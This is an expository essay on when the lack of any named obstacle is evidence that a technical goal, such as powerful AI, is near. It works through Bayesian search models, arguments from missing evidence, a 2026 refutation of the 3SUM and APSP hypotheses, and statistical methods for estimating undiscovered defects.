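# When "no known obstacles" is evidence that a technical goal is near

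## The argument and its four steps

Someone who makes the no-obstacles argument observes that no one can name an obstacle to a technical goal and concludes that people will reach it soon. An obstacle here is a fact or a missing piece of knowledge that stops or seriously delays a project. People have applied the argument to fusion power, large engineering projects and artificial intelligence (AI).

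Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, made the argument in November 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when "powerful AI" would arrive. They meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in every relevant discipline and can work by itself for days or weeks. This is close to what others call general AI, or AGI, which can do the full range of human intellectual work. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei first said that in about two years models had gone from the level of a high school student to that of an undergraduate and then to the beginnings of a PhD. Anyone who eyeballed that rate, he said, would expect powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. He added, "We are rapidly running out of truly convincing blockers." He said there had been many more in 2020, and having seen most of them overcome, he suspected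 the rest would be too.

Amodei hedged all this. He called it a hunch, not a scientific prediction, thought a mild delay was the most likely outcome, and allowed that powerful AI might still not come for a hundred years. Besides the lack of blockers, he cited the trend and his own experience of experts explaining why progress was about to stop. They said models would master grammar but never meaning, or would write a good sentence but never a good paragraph. Each time, he said, researchers found a way around the problem or larger models overcame it. The no-obstacles argument rarely appears without other evidence of this kind, so it is hard to tell how much support it provides alone. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an essay that doubts AGI is near, calls the argument without such evidence the "no blockers" intuition.

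People also make the argument about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including where no one can check. Some think no hard problem remains there. But Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, as PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported.

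### From "none named" to "soon"

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. No one can name an obstacle to the goal.
2. So no obstacle exists.
3. So people will reach the goal.
4. So they will reach it soon.

Any of these can be false even when everything before it is true. Suppose a couple want to add a room to the back of their house, and their builder walks round the garden and says he can see nothing to stop it. A neighbour whom nobody asked may know that the main sewer runs under the lawn, so someone can name an obstacle. There may also be an obstacle that nobody knows about, such as an old well where the foundations should go. Even if the ground is sound, the couple may take jobs abroad and never build. (If a change of plan counted as an obstacle, no one could ever say that a project faced none, so the argument's premise could never be established.) Or they may build the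 room, but take two years instead of one because every stage runs a few weeks longer than they had hoped.

These worries are small for a house extension. The builder has finished dozens of extensions and knows what usually goes wrong, so when he says he sees no problem, he is drawing on that experience. The designer of a first-of-its-kind nuclear reactor has much less experience to support the same statement. Hundreds of specialists in different firms each understand part of the reactor, and one of them may know of a fault that the project's leaders have never heard about. This happens fairly often in ordinary projects. Browning notes in *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects* that investigations of catastrophes and overruns commonly find that someone on the project knew a key fact that never reached the people in charge.

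The reactor's designer faces other problems that the builder does not. No one has run such a reactor, so hidden faults have had no chance to appear. A reactor that works may still cost more than any utility will pay. Qualifying its materials could take a decade even if they pass every test.

Reaching a goal and reaching it soon are separate claims, and careful forecasters give them separate probabilities. In February 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei put 90% on reaching a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He described reaching it in only one to three years as more like a 50/50 hunch. He also said the world did not have it yet. By June he had made the timing conditional, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, the observed regularities by which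 models improve with more computing power, hold for another year or two. Someone could agree with him about every obstacle and accept the ten-year forecast but reject the short one.

### Kinds of obstacle

"No known obstacle" can describe several different situations, depending on how much people know about the obstacle and what it would take to overcome it.

Some obstacles are known to people on the project but unsolved. Amodei gave an example in the February 2026 interview. Developers can train a model on code because a computer can check whether the code works, but no quick check exists for a plan to reach Mars or for a novel. He expects skill at checkable tasks to carry over to the others, and says it already does to a substantial degree. Still, the little fundamental doubt he has left is about the tasks without quick checks.

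Other obstacles are known but believed solved. In 2024 many people expected AI developers to run out of training text. Amodei thought this possible but unlikely, because models can produce their own training data. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself and became better than any human. People stop counting such an obstacle once they trust the remedy, which may happen before anyone has tried it at the scale required. A method that works for Go, where the rules decide who won, might not work for everything else.

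An unknown unknown is an obstacle that no one has thought of. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the phrase famous in 2002, though people in American defence procurement were already using it in the 1960s. The standard example from aviation is metal fatigue, which brought down de Havilland Comet airliners in the 1950s. A list of risks can't describe an unknown unknown, but it can allow for one. When Amodei listed for Fridman the ways that progress might end, he included the possibility that models would just stop improving "for a reason we don't understand."

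What it would take to overcome an obstacle matters just as much. No amount of money or talent can overcome a physical impossibility, such as a perpetual-motion machine. Few people think general AI is physically impossible. Amodei expects no ceiling below the human level because humans already do the things in question.

No one can schedule a missing idea, because someone may have it tomorrow or in fifty years. Amodei acknowledged in 2024 that AI might need a new architecture (the network's basic design) or a new training technique, though he had seen no sign of this. He recalled earlier cases in which models seemed to stop improving because of numerical instability in training, until researchers found a fix.

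Other obstacles are costly engineering problems, which people know roughly how to solve given money and time. Amodei put the leading companies' spending in 2024 at around a billion dollars, and expected them to want hundred-billion-dollar computing clusters by 2027. In 2026 he said that getting models to take in much longer texts at once was an engineering problem, not a research problem. In an earlier interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he had likewise distinguished a flaw in the fundamental theory from practical problems such as running out of data or computing power.

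When people say there are no obstacles to a goal, they often mean only that no law of physics forbids it and no new ideas are needed. The engineering could still take twenty years.

### What a search can find

Whether the lack of a named obstacle is evidence that a goal is near depends on who has looked for one and how. A search here means any activity that could reveal an obstacle: thinking, expert review, calculation, testing or building. The other terms needed to judge a search are easiest to explain with a literal one, the hunt for Air France Flight 447.

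Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Investigators worked out that the wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position. Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon designed to emit sound underwater, but two ships listened for 31 days without hearing either. Sonar searches in August 2009 and in the spring of 2010 also failed. The French accident investigators then asked a group of analysts to map the probability that the wreck lay in each patch of seabed. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they drew the map.

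They began with a prior, the probability assigned to something before considering new evidence. Theirs combined an even spread of probability over the whole circle, data from nine earlier accidents in which pilots had lost control at cruising height, and a calculation of where the recovered bodies had drifted from. They then revised it for each failed search in turn. The revised probability, called the posterior, became the prior for the next search.

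The size of each revision depended on the detection probability, the chance that a search would have found the thing if it had been there. The analysts put the chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres at 0.9, and lowered it to 0.77 to allow for crash damage. They refused to go above 0.9 for any sensor, because manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic about their own equipment. They trusted the air and surface search even less. It had found no debris for almost six days, which seemed so odd that they put the chance that it had been ineffective for unknown reasons at 70%.

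A search's reach is a separate matter, and means the range of conditions in which the search can reveal anything at all. The sonar used in August 2009 could pick up objects the size of oil drums, and the analysts gave it a 0.9 chance of detecting the wreck if it lay anywhere inside the rectangle covered, but the wreck was outside it. For a new technology, reach is usually a range of scale, difficulty or capability. Engineers who test a reactor at a tenth of full power may find every fault that appears at that level and still know nothing about faults that begin at half power.

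The analysts had lowered the probability that the wreck lay where the ships had listened, but they had not ruled the area out. Because they doubted the beacons, they also drew a second map that assumed both had failed. In April 2011, after a week, searchers found the wreck in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. The ships had missed it because the beacons had failed. Investigators later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery and got no signal. A published comment, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), observes that the searchers would not have found the plane if they had treated the area as empty because someone had already searched it.

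Everyone knew that the wreck existed but not where it was, whereas people who look for obstacles do not know whether there is one to find. The same reasoning still applies. A failed search makes an obstacle less probable, and the reduction is larger when the search was more likely to find an obstacle if one existed.

### Two slogans

People who argue about missing evidence tend to use one of two slogans. The more familiar is "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Rumsfeld used it in June 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it against those who concluded that there is no intelligent life on other planets because we have seen no sign of it. University of Queensland's *You look but do not find* describes the slogan as a received truth and gives the example of the physicist Marcelo Gleiser, who used it against atheism. The opposite slogan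 is "absence of evidence *is* evidence of absence."

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, sides with the second, under certain conditions. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is evidence that no bear has come by recently, because tracks are more likely after a visit than without one. But if the owner has a guest who covers up bear tracks, the snow will be smooth whether or not a bear came, so smooth snow is no longer evidence that none did. Seeing no tracks is also not evidence if the owner never looked outside. Stephens adds that even when the conditions hold, the argument shows only in which direction to revise a belief, not how far.

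Which slogan applies depends on how thorough the search was and what it covered. An investor who has read the prospectus for a new reactor and noticed no obstacle has barely looked for one. An engineer who has kept the fuel at full operating temperature for five years without trouble has good evidence about the fuel, but that test provides no evidence about the pumps.

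## How much a failed search for obstacles should change a probability

Suppose a company has designed a pump for molten salt, and its engineers think there is an even chance that a flaw in the design would stop the pump from working. They send the drawings to an outside reviewer, who finds nothing wrong. How much this should reassure the engineers depends on the prior, p, which is the probability they gave to a flaw before the review, and the detection probability, d, which is the chance that this reviewer would have found the flaw if there was one.

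### One possible obstacle

If fifty of a hundred companies in this position have a flawed pump, weak reviewers who find only a fifth of such flaws (d = 0.2) will catch ten and miss forty. Those forty companies and the fifty with sound pumps all get a clean report, so the probability that a pump is flawed after a clean report is 40/90, or about 0.44. Strong reviewers (d = 0.9) will catch forty-five flaws and miss five. Five of the fifty-five companies with a clean report then have a flawed pump, and the probability falls to about 0.09.

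The same reasoning works for any p and d. There are two ways for searchers to find nothing. Either there is no obstacle, which has probability 1 − p, or there is one and they missed it, which has probability p(1 − d). Together these come to 1 − pd. The posterior is the share of that total in which they missed an obstacle:

posterior = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

When d is 0, this equals p. A reviewer who never opens the drawings will report no flaw in any of the hundred pumps, so the companies learn nothing from his report.

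| Prior | d = 0 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

An engineer who was 90% sure of a flaw should still think it almost as likely as not after a strong review. So two people can agree completely about how good a search was and still disagree about whether an obstacle remains. (Someone who is certain of an obstacle will stay certain, however good the search.)

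A failed search multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 1 − d, whatever those odds were. To lower the probability of an obstacle from 50% to 5%, the search would need a detection probability, d, of about 0.95. Even at 0.9, the highest value the Flight 447 analysts would assign to any sensor, a single search cuts the odds only tenfold.

Each further search multiplies the odds again, provided that the searches don't all miss for the same reason. Ten independent reviewers with a d of 0.2 are together about as good as one with a d of 0.9. But if all ten rely on the same computer model and it leaves out corrosion, they are no better than one reviewer at finding a corrosion problem. The two ships that listened for Flight 447 both failed because they relied on the same dead beacons.

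The formula covers one possible obstacle, and a project that may have several needs a different calculation. The formula also assumes that reviewers never report a flaw that isn't there. If they raise a false alarm about a fraction a of the sound designs, a clean report multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − d)/(1 − a). With d at 0.9 and a at 0.3, an even chance of a flaw falls to 0.125, slightly above the 0.09 it would reach without false alarms. But if a equals d, a clean report doesn't change the odds, because the reviewers object to sound designs as often as to flawed ones.

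Logicians traditionally called this kind of reasoning the argument from ignorance and classed it as a fallacy. Stephens notes that Douglas Walton defended some instances of it by adding the premise that if the claim were true, I would have evidence for it. That amounts to setting d at 1, which real searches never reach. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford were the first to analyze the argument with probabilities, which they used to measure how strong a given instance is. Elliott Sober did similar work on gaps in the fossil record. Hahn and Oaksford also found in experiments that people commonly accept arguments from ignorance.

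### Missing arguments on both sides

People who discuss a distant technology can seldom test for an obstacle directly. They look for a good argument that there is one, and there may be several such arguments or none. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, work out when failing to find any argument for a claim is evidence that the claim is false. Their example is the existence of God. If the claim is instead "there is an obstacle", and the person considering it is an engineer, their four conditions are these:

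1. The engineer is not certain how many good arguments for an obstacle exist, counting the ones that nobody has thought of.
2. The more such arguments exist, the more probable an obstacle is, or at least it is no less probable.
3. The more such arguments exist, the less likely she is to have found none, or at least she is no more likely to.
4. Once the number of arguments is fixed, it makes no difference whether she has found any. If she somehow learned that exactly ten good arguments existed, her failure to think of one would not reassure her.

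Conditions 2 and 3 allow for ties, so the theorem adds a requirement. There must be two different numbers of arguments, both of which she considers possible, such that the larger number makes an obstacle strictly more probable and makes it strictly less likely that she finds nothing. Given all this, finding no argument lowers the probability of an obstacle. (In the November 2017 preprint the last two inequalities are printed the wrong way round, but the conditions leave no doubt about which way they should go.)

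The proof is short. Write yᵢ for the probability that exactly i good arguments exist, hᵢ for the probability of an obstacle in that case, and fᵢ for the probability of finding none of them. Then

P(obstacle and nothing found) − P(obstacle) × P(nothing found) = ½ Σ yᵢyⱼ(hᵢ − hⱼ)(fᵢ − fⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j. Whenever h goes up, f goes down or stays level, so every term is zero or negative, and the extra requirement makes at least one of them negative. The formula for the pump is the special case in which there is one argument if the flaw exists and none if it doesn't.

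An investor who knows no engineering does not meet the requirement. He would find no arguments whether there were none or twenty, so f is always 1 and every term is zero.

Eva and Hartmann add what they call a strong restriction on their result, which is that the same theorem applies to the opposite claim. If finding no argument for God's existence counts against it, then finding no argument for God's non-existence counts for it, and they accuse anyone who considers only one of these of "selective epistemic vision". For a technical goal, the argument on the other side is a demonstration that people can reach it. Someone who points out that no one has named an obstacle to a new kind of reactor should also say that no one has built one or shown in detail that it would work.

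Counting the builders' failure as well as the reviewers' can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the probability of an obstacle starts at 0.5, and reviewers who had a 50% chance of finding one if it existed (d = 0.5) find nothing. The probability falls to 0.33. But suppose several teams have also spent ten years trying to build the reactor without success, and would have had a 60% chance of succeeding by now if there were no obstacle. If the two failures are related only through whether an obstacle exists, the probability of an obstacle rises to 0.56, slightly above the initial 0.5.

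Norwood Russell Hanson, the philosopher whose argument about God prompted the paper, avoided this restriction by treating claims that something exists differently from claims that it doesn't. He held that nobody needs a separate argument against green goblins, because the lack of any reason to believe in them is already the argument. Eva and Hartmann call this position controversial but allow that, for anyone who accepts it, considering only one side is legitimate. Hanson's rule can't favour the optimist about a technical goal, though, because "there is an obstacle" and "there is a design that works" are both claims that something exists. Under his rule, we would disbelieve in both the obstacle and the design until someone produced one of them.

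### When the problem is too hard for the searchers

Everything so far assumes that people know d, and they rarely do. Physicists face a similar difficulty when they trust a theory because no one has thought of a rival. From the 1980s, particle physicists believed something like the Higgs mechanism had to be right, because they knew of no other theory that fitted the data. Some defend string theory in the same way. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether such trust can be rational before any experiment has tested the theory.

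Like an engineer who has found no obstacle, these physicists reason from a failed search. They have looked for a rival theory for a long time and found none, so they infer that there are few rivals to find, and that their theory is therefore more likely to be right, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Dawid and colleagues prove that the failure does raise the probability of the theory, under assumptions much like those of Eva and Hartmann, who adapted their theorem from this one. The result holds even if there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as one isn't certain that there are.

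Dawid and colleagues also include a second variable for everything besides the number of rivals that affects whether scientists find one, such as how hard the problem is, how clever the scientists are, and what computers and mathematics they have. This variable is the source of the argument's main weakness, which they concede. A failed search is evidence that there are few rivals, but it is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and it may support the second conclusion more strongly. To use the argument in a real case, they write, one would have to show that the failed search supports the theory more than it supports this other explanation, and that is hard to prove in general.

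The same is true of obstacles. Suppose the pump company doesn't know whether its reviewer is strong (d = 0.9) or weak (d = 0.1) and thinks both equally likely. The prior for a flaw is 0.5 as before, and the reviewer finds nothing. The probabilities of the four possible situations in which that can happen are:

- sound pump, strong reviewer: 0.25
- sound pump, weak reviewer: 0.25
- flawed pump, strong reviewer who missed the flaw: 0.025
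- flawed pump, weak reviewer who missed the flaw: 0.225

These add up to 0.75. Cases with a flaw account for 0.25 of that, so the company should lower its probability that the pump has a flaw from 0.5 to one third. Cases with a weak reviewer account for 0.475 of the same total, so it should raise its probability that the reviewer is weak from 0.5 to 0.63.

After one search, the uncertainty about the reviewer makes no difference. The probability of a flaw is one third, just as it would be if the company knew that d was exactly 0.5. The uncertainty matters when the same reviewer keeps looking. Suppose he makes ten passes through the drawings, each with a fresh chance of spotting the flaw, and finds nothing. If the company knew that d was 0.5 on each pass, the probability of a flaw would now be about one in a thousand. If he may be weak, it is still 0.15, because a weak reviewer could easily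 miss the flaw ten times. A long record of failed searches by the same people, using the same methods, is therefore much weaker evidence than one would calculate by multiplying together the chances of a miss on each search.

Dawid and colleagues' theorem assumes that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals, which suits physics better than engineering. In engineering, the number of obstacles and the difficulty of finding them probably rise together, because a new field tends to have more hidden problems and fewer people who know where to look for them. Suppose a project is equally likely to belong to a mature field, with a 0.2 chance of an obstacle and a d of 0.9, or a new one, with a 0.8 chance of an obstacle and a d of 0.1. The prior is still 0.5, but after a failed search the probability of an obstacle is 0.43, compared with one third when the quality of the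 search was unrelated to the number of problems. A failed search still can't make an obstacle more likely if searchers raise no false alarms, because they are then certain to find nothing when there is no obstacle.

Dawid and colleagues expect empiricists to object that scientists' failure to think of something is a fact about scientists, and so can't support a theory about nature. They reply that such facts bear on the theory indirectly, as evidence of how many rival theories there are. The objection is weaker for I-beams and pumps than for string theory, because engineers can test them. It is strong again when people have only thought about a technology and never tried it.

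A more practical difficulty is that scientists will put different numbers into the model, and so disagree about how much a failed search should change the probability. Dawid and colleagues suggest settling this by looking at the research programme's record. If its earlier theories kept making correct predictions, they probably had few rivals, and perhaps the new theory has few as well. They admit that this proposal is informal and only a partial answer. For obstacles, the equivalent is to estimate d from how often similar reviewers, looking at similar projects, found the problems that later turned up. If a company's last ten pumps passed review and then failed in service, it has good evidence that d is low.

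### A search that failed for decades

In October 2026, computer scientists learned how strong the evidence from one of their own failed searches had been. The search concerned two problems, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. The task in 3SUM is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths, it is to find the shortest route between every two places in a network of n places. The textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for shortest paths, so doubling the length of the list quadruples the work for 3SUM.

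For decades people looked for algorithms with a smaller exponent for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). They found none, and most concluded that none existed. This reasoning has the same form as the no-obstacles argument, with a fast algorithm in place of an obstacle. The conclusions became known as the 3SUM hypothesis and the APSP hypothesis. According to Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022), computational geometers were the first to base other results on 3SUM, and network researchers had been doing the same with shortest paths since at least the early 2000s. If a geometry problem was at least as hard as 3SUM, geometers took that as a reason to stop looking for a fast solution.

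The one warning had come in 2014, when Grønlund and Pettie, in *Threesomes, Degenerates, and Love Triangles*, refuted the strictest form of the 3SUM hypothesis, that no algorithm can solve the problem in less than n² time. Their improvement was too small to lower the exponent below 2, and researchers went on relying on the weaker hypothesis that no algorithm could.

In about 2024, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing the weaker hypothesis. He posted them after it was refuted, in *A More Impressive Use of AI than Proving the Unique Game Conjecture* (2026) on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Lance Fortnow. He wrote that lots of people had worked on 3SUM without success, which "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting." He also regretted having no theorem to support his belief.

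Others were at least as confident. In 2022, Chan and colleagues derived further results from real-number versions of the two hypotheses in a paper titled *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*. As late as February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues called the limit on 3SUM a "long-standing barrier" in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*. Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT co-authored both papers.

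Eight months later, Vassilevska Williams and Josh Alman of Columbia University published the refutation. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995. It also refutes the real-number versions. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research version to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found a fast way to solve that problem, in a single session with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result, and Claude verified the main theorems in the proof checker Lean.

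The improvement is tiny: for a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% less than n². To halve the work, the list would need more than 10^376 numbers, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Even this overstates the gain, because the formulas leave out constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as enormous. Anyone who had inferred from the failed search that no one would soon solve 3SUM much faster in practice was right. A failed search is weaker evidence for the hypothesis itself, under which no improvement in the exponent was possible, however small. People who look for a large improvement may have a good chance of finding one if it exists, but still miss a reduction of 0.0008 in the exponent.

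#### Why people missed it

The new algorithm largely combines existing techniques. Mathematicians already knew how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into a question about triangles in a network, and how to turn that question into one about multiplying two long, thin matrices (tables of numbers) when only some entries of the answer are wanted. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes every entry by splitting the multiplication into smaller and smaller ones. The new algorithm skips the smaller multiplications that don't contribute to a wanted entry. Skipping them would save little with most methods of this kind, but it works here because Coppersmith's method uses an algebraic identity, due to Arnold Schönhage, in which many entries share the same intermediate results.

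*A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026), which followed in the same month, shows how the sharing works. In this version, each entry is the sum of six products from a common pool, minus one product of its own. The pool is small compared with the number of entries, so each product in the pool is used in many entries. Karingula and Lovett also had help from AI agents. Their exponents are weaker, but their proof is much simpler. The algorithm had been hard to find but was not especially hard to explain afterwards.

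Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had earlier tried, without success, to skip branches in this way using other identities, including a well-known one by Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. These two leading experts had the right idea but tried it on the wrong identities. To outsiders, their failure would have looked like further evidence that no faster algorithm existed.

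The search was also narrow. Most earlier work had turned 3SUM and shortest paths into triangle problems on networks with three parts of roughly equal size. The new algorithm needs one part to be far smaller than the other two, and it doesn't speed up the equal case. Researchers could have studied the equal case for another thirty years without finding this algorithm.

The many failures were also less independent than they seemed. Computer scientists had shown that dozens of problems are equivalent to 3SUM or to shortest paths, meaning that a faster method for one gives a faster method for all the others in its group. Each failure to speed up one of these problems therefore looked like a separate failed search for the same thing. But people had tried much the same tools on all of them, and matrix multiplication had seemed useful only for a different sort of triangle problem. If those tools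 lack one that is needed, every search that relies on them will fail. When the missing tool arrived, the equivalences meant that it sped up all of these problems at once, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams count this as a success for the theory that had linked them.

Eva and Hartmann's restriction also applies here. No one had found a faster algorithm, but no one had proved that there wasn't one, except for computers limited to certain operations. There were even signs that one might exist. Researchers had long known of fast solutions to both problems in some more powerful theoretical models of computing, but they knew of none for satisfiability, the other problem whose hardness the field relied on most.

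The refutation of 3SUM alone would not show that everyone had been overconfident, since people who give 95% to each of twenty hypotheses should expect one of them to fail. But later in October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a similar belief about satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Gasarch counted four of his favourite assumptions about hard problems that had been settled by the start of November, and only one, the Unique Games Conjecture, had turned out to be true. That is a poor record for four widely held beliefs, but the sample is small and leaves out every assumption that AI models have attacked without success.

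Other beliefs of this kind have since held up. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that in late November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture that certain algebraic formulas cannot be calculated efficiently. The same page reports that in October OpenAI had found a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Gasarch had thought that if AI models searched for another 35 days or so and produced nothing better, he would begin to believe that 2.25 was the best possible exponent. Before the end of November, OpenAI proved that it was, at least for methods that use only ordinary arithmetic.

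## Estimating the obstacles not yet found from those already found

The pump company was worried about one flaw, and its reviewer found nothing. On most projects, though, people have already found and dealt with several obstacles and want to know how many are left. Statisticians can estimate this from the record of who found what, and how often. Their methods come partly from counting animals and breaking codes, and software engineers now use them to estimate how many bugs a program still has.

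### Two reviewers and their overlap

Suppose two reviewers separately read the drawings of a new pump. The first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, so she seems to catch about half of all the flaws. Her 10 are therefore about half of the total, which is about 20. Together the reviewers have found 16, so about four are still unfound.

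In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ flaws and m flaws are on both lists, then

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

A small overlap means many flaws remain. If only two flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60 flaws, and the reviewers would have missed 40 of them.

Ecologists call this capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many in the next catch have marks. The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose a pump has 20 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each reviewer will find about 20 flaws, just over 16 of them will be on both lists, and the formula will give a total of about 24. Together the reviewers will already have found almost that many, so they will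 conclude that hardly any remain, when there are about 16 left.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, found the same bias in real inspections, where most estimates were too low. Software professionals at NASA had inspected documents whose defects the researchers already knew, such as a 17-page cash machine specification that contained 29 defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the formula was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had a median error of 5% to 16%. Inspections usually leave many defects to estimate. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review in which the average inspection found only 57% of the defects in code and design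 documents.

No version of the formula can account for flaws that none of the reviewers could have found, so the estimate will be too low if there are any. If the reviewers divide the work, so that one reads only the mechanical drawings and the other only the electrical ones, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

If neither reviewer finds anything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Someone who argues that a goal is near because nobody has named an obstacle therefore can't use capture-recapture to estimate how many obstacles remain unfound.

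### Problems seen only once

While breaking German Enigma codes at Bletchley Park, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed another method, which estimates the chance that the next find will be of a new kind. Suppose the pump company has logged 50 breakdowns, four of which have causes that appear only once in the log. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next breakdown will have a new cause is 4/50, or 8%.

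If the 50 breakdowns in the log were shuffled, the last one would have a new cause only if no other breakdown in the log shared that cause. This is true of four of the 50, so the chance is 8%. The next breakdown should be about as likely to have a new cause, or slightly less likely, because 50 breakdowns will have come before it instead of 49.

For this reason the estimate tends to be a little too high. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends it to software companies deciding whether to release a program. But the estimate is an upper bound only on average. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%, yet the estimate was too low in almost half the runs.

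*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Böhme ran one on a widely used image library for a week without a crash. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the code had come up exactly once. The chance that the next input would do something new, such as take a new path or cause a first crash, was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was less than one in a million.

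The number of remaining paths is harder to estimate, because very rare things leave almost no trace in the record. A program with a thousand bugs, each triggered by one input in a trillion, would have produced much the same log as a program with no bugs. A related formula, which uses the numbers of paths seen once and seen twice, estimated that about 1,430 paths were still undiscovered after 12 hours and about 110 after 24 hours. By the end of the week, when the fuzzer had almost stopped finding new paths, it had found only about 450 more than at 12 hours and about 300 more than at 24 hours. The first estimate was therefore far too high and the second too low.

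Böhme notes that his figures cover only the inputs that this fuzzer could generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how a company can use Good-Turing to estimate the risk from an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than its own. The estimate doesn't cover an attacker with better tools.

### Why finding obstacles can be bad news

A field that has had many obstacles may have many more ahead, even if it has overcome every one so far. People sometimes argue instead that such a field must be running out of obstacles. A small model shows when it is right to expect many more.

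Suppose a company is designing a new kind of reactor and doesn't know how many obstacles it faces. The number follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if many different things could go wrong and each was unlikely. The mean, λ, depends on how difficult the field is, and the company doesn't know it either. Its prior for λ is a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 1/3, which has a mean of 3 and makes small values the most likely, but leaves a 5% chance that λ is above 9. The company's search finds each obstacle with probability d = 0.5, and its engineers solve whatever they find.

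Before the search, the chance that there are no obstacles is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 0.25. If the search finds k obstacles, the distribution for λ changes to one with shape 1 + k and rate 1/3 + d. The chance that no obstacle remains is then

[(1/3 + d) / (1/3 + 1)]ᵏ⁺¹ = 0.625ᵏ⁺¹

| Obstacles found and solved | Chance that none remains | Average number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.2 |
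| 2 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 3.6 |

A company that has found and solved two obstacles is about as likely to face another as it was before it started looking. If it has solved five, it should expect three or four more. Each obstacle it solves leaves one fewer, but having found it is also evidence that the field is difficult.

This happens only because the company is so unsure how many obstacles to expect. If it knew that λ was 3, the chance that none remained would be 0.22 however many it had found. And if it has a complete list, every solved obstacle leaves one fewer. A builder who needs six permits and has obtained five needs only one more. In general, finds predict more finds when the variance of the company's prior for the number of obstacles is greater than its mean, and predict fewer when it is smaller. (In the reactor example, the variance is 12 and the mean is 3.)

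Past discoveries of obstacles also stop being a bad sign once further searches find no new ones. Suppose the company found five obstacles and then searched again, with the same 50% chance of finding each one it had missed. If the second search finds nothing, the chance that none remains rises from 0.06 to 0.29. It rises to 0.55 after a third empty search and 0.75 after a fourth. Anyone who points out that a field has overcome its obstacles should therefore also say when the last new one was found.

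Software engineers have tested whether the parts of a program where testers find many faults go on to produce more. Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson reported in 2000 that they did not. They wrote that if this held generally, the number of faults found before release would be "worse than nothing" as a guide to a module's quality (quoted in Pipitone, 2009, *Paper: Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System*). But two replications found the opposite, according to FORRT's *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies. One of them, *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013), used five releases of a telecommunications system.

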